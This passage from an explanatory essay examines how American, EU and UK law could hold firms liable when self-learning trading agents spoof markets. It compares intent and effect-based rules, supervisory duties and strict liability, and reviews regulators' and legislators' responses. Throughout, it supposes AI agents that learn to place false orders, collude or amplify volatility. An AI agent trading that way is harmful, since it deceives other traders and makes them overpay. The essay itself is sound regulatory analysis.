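The exclusion of recklessness also has limits. According to the CFTC, orders that never trade can disrupt the closing period by sending false signals, and recklessness is enough for a violation during that period. An agent that spoofed while an exchange was determining the day's settlement price could therefore expose a reckless firm to a penalty that the same orders might not bring at other times. The CFTC's general rule against manipulative and deceptive devices, which Scopino wanted to apply to pinging, covers reckless as well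 as intentional conduct at any time of day.

Congress also gave the CFTC power to make rules against other practices that disrupt "fair and equitable trading". Without a new law, the agency could try to use that power to prohibit reckless false orders by algorithms. A firm would probably argue that Congress chose to require intent for spoofing, and a court might agree.

For shares, American authorities rely on broader laws against fraud and manipulation. In *Spoofing and its Regulation*, Fox, Glosten and Guan (2022) conclude from the economics of trading that spoofing is socially undesirable and offer what they consider a sounder basis for treating it as illegal under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The economic case also applies to a learned policy, because a buyer who overpays loses the same amount whether or not anyone intended it. That case supports making firms responsible for their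 algorithms, but a prosecutor would still have to prove whatever state of mind the law requires.

### When the effect is enough

The EU's civil rule avoids much of this difficulty. A misleading signal can be enough to break the rule, so a firm cannot escape liability simply by showing that nobody planned the false orders. The UK kept the same basic rule after leaving the EU. Criminal cases generally still depend on the accused person's state of mind.

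Large genuine orders also move other traders, so an effect-based rule needs another way to separate misleading orders from honest ones. The EU rule therefore lets a trader defend an order by showing that it was placed for legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. A firm that cannot explain why its agent placed an order may find this hard, so the agent's opacity could count against the firm even though it offers protection under an intent-based rule.

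The EU's main weakness is more likely to be detection. *AI trading and the limits of the EU MAR enforcement regime* questions whether European enforcement is a credible deterrent, because trading is spread across many venues and countries, and self-learning systems make it harder to decide who is liable. If regulators rarely notice the pattern, p(π) stays small even though the case would be easier to prove.

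### Duties that do not depend on intent

A regulator may not need to prove spoofing if it can show that the firm failed to control its algorithm. Several existing rules point in this direction:

- The SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to maintain controls over the orders they send, including those of their clients.
- The CFTC requires registered firms to supervise their trading diligently, although a firm that trades only its own money may not have to register.
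- The EU's standard for algorithmic trading firms, RTS 6, requires them to test algorithms, monitor for manipulation and be able to cancel all their orders at once.

Exchanges have also adopted their own express bans on spoofing, which they enforce alongside the National Futures Association, the American futures industry's self-regulatory body (Mark, 2021). CME Group's Rule 575 goes further than the federal ban by also prohibiting orders placed with reckless disregard for their effect on orderly trading.

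These duties weaken the argument that the law is about to fail. Azzutti and Stiehl themselves note that trading algorithms must already, at least formally, be predictable, controllable and explainable. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, published by the Dutch markets regulator AFM in 2023, lists the articles of RTS 6 that a lack of explainability might affect. A firm that cannot explain its algorithm may therefore breach its duties even if the algorithm has not manipulated the market.

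Reformers could go further and adopt strict liability, under which a firm pays for its algorithm's false orders however careful it was. An invented example shows how the rules change a firm's incentive to test. Suppose an untested agent has a 30% chance of learning to spoof and a tested one 3%. Testing costs $100,000, regulators detect a spoofing agent 25% of the time, and the fine is $4 million. Under the intent rule, regulators can prove intent in only 5% of the cases they detect.

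| Rule | Expected fine without testing | Expected fine with testing | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm pays only if it intended to spoof | $15,000 | $1,500 | No |
| The firm pays if its agent spoofs and it did not test | $300,000 | $0 | Yes |
| The firm pays whenever its agent spoofs | $300,000 | $30,000 | Yes |

Testing also costs the firm any profit the prevented spoofing would have earned. With these numbers, testing still pays under both stricter rules if a spoofing agent would earn less than about $630,000.

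A duty to test gives the firm no reason to do more than the required tests. This matters if the agent keeps learning, because *The Agentic Regulator* argues that validating a system once before deployment is inadequate when its behaviour changes. Under strict liability, the firm still expects $30,000 in fines, so it has a reason to look for better tests. But regulators would have to define a false order without mentioning intent. If the definition is too broad, market makers will pay fines for honest cancellations and quote less, much as they seem to have done when Italy charged for orders.

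The EU's AI Act does little to settle the choice, because its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not algorithmic trading. In *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading*, Azzutti (2024) still looks to the Act for lessons on governing trading algorithms.

### Where regulators stand

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed the risks of AI trading in a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep*. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He said that if the Bank became concerned, it would tend to speak to the firms first and then to regulators.

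In April, the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) listed greater use of AI in financial markets among four areas that the committee monitors, and suggested that the adoption of more advanced AI was still at an early stage. By November, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Later that month, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the full committee had examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information.

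These warnings mainly concern financial stability. They may lead to closer supervision, but they do not change the expected fine for spoofing, which in the UK depends on the FCA and the courts.

Other regulators have mostly pointed to existing duties. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded regulated firms that their legal obligations still apply when they use AI. The same year, ESMA said that the management of firms providing retail investment services is responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. Neither statement explains how to prove spoofing by an agent that nobody told to spoof.

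The SEC emphasises flexibility. *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* cites the late 1990s, when the agency gave new electronic trading systems room to develop, as an example to follow. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology.

### Retail agents divide the responsibility

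The SEC now also has to deal with agents that trade for ordinary investors. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe* (2026), the broker Public began offering them in March 2026, and Robinhood let customers connect AI agents to share-trading accounts in May. Robinhood describes these agents as third-party tools that it does not control, supervise or audit.

This arrangement makes it even harder for a fine to change an agent's behaviour. The customer sets the goal, an AI company trains the model, and the broker sends the orders. A fine on the customer would not change the model's training or the broker's controls. The customer could only change the instructions or stop using the agent.

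In June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of the House of Representatives sent the SEC 13 questions about such agents. Several questions concern who could prevent spoofing, though the members did not mention it by name. They asked what liability AI developers bear, and whether using an outside agent reduces a broker's duty to supervise. They also asked whether the SEC had required limits on order size or procedures for approving trades, and whether it had analysed how well particular models can comply with laws against manipulation.

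Making developers liable would give them a reason to change how they train their models. A clear duty on brokers would encourage them to block suspicious orders, which works even if nobody can retrain the model. Brokers are also better placed to detect spoofing because they see a customer's orders on both sides of the book, unless the customer splits them between two brokers, as Wang allegedly did.

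Foster and Sherman asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reports finding no public reply as of 13 August.
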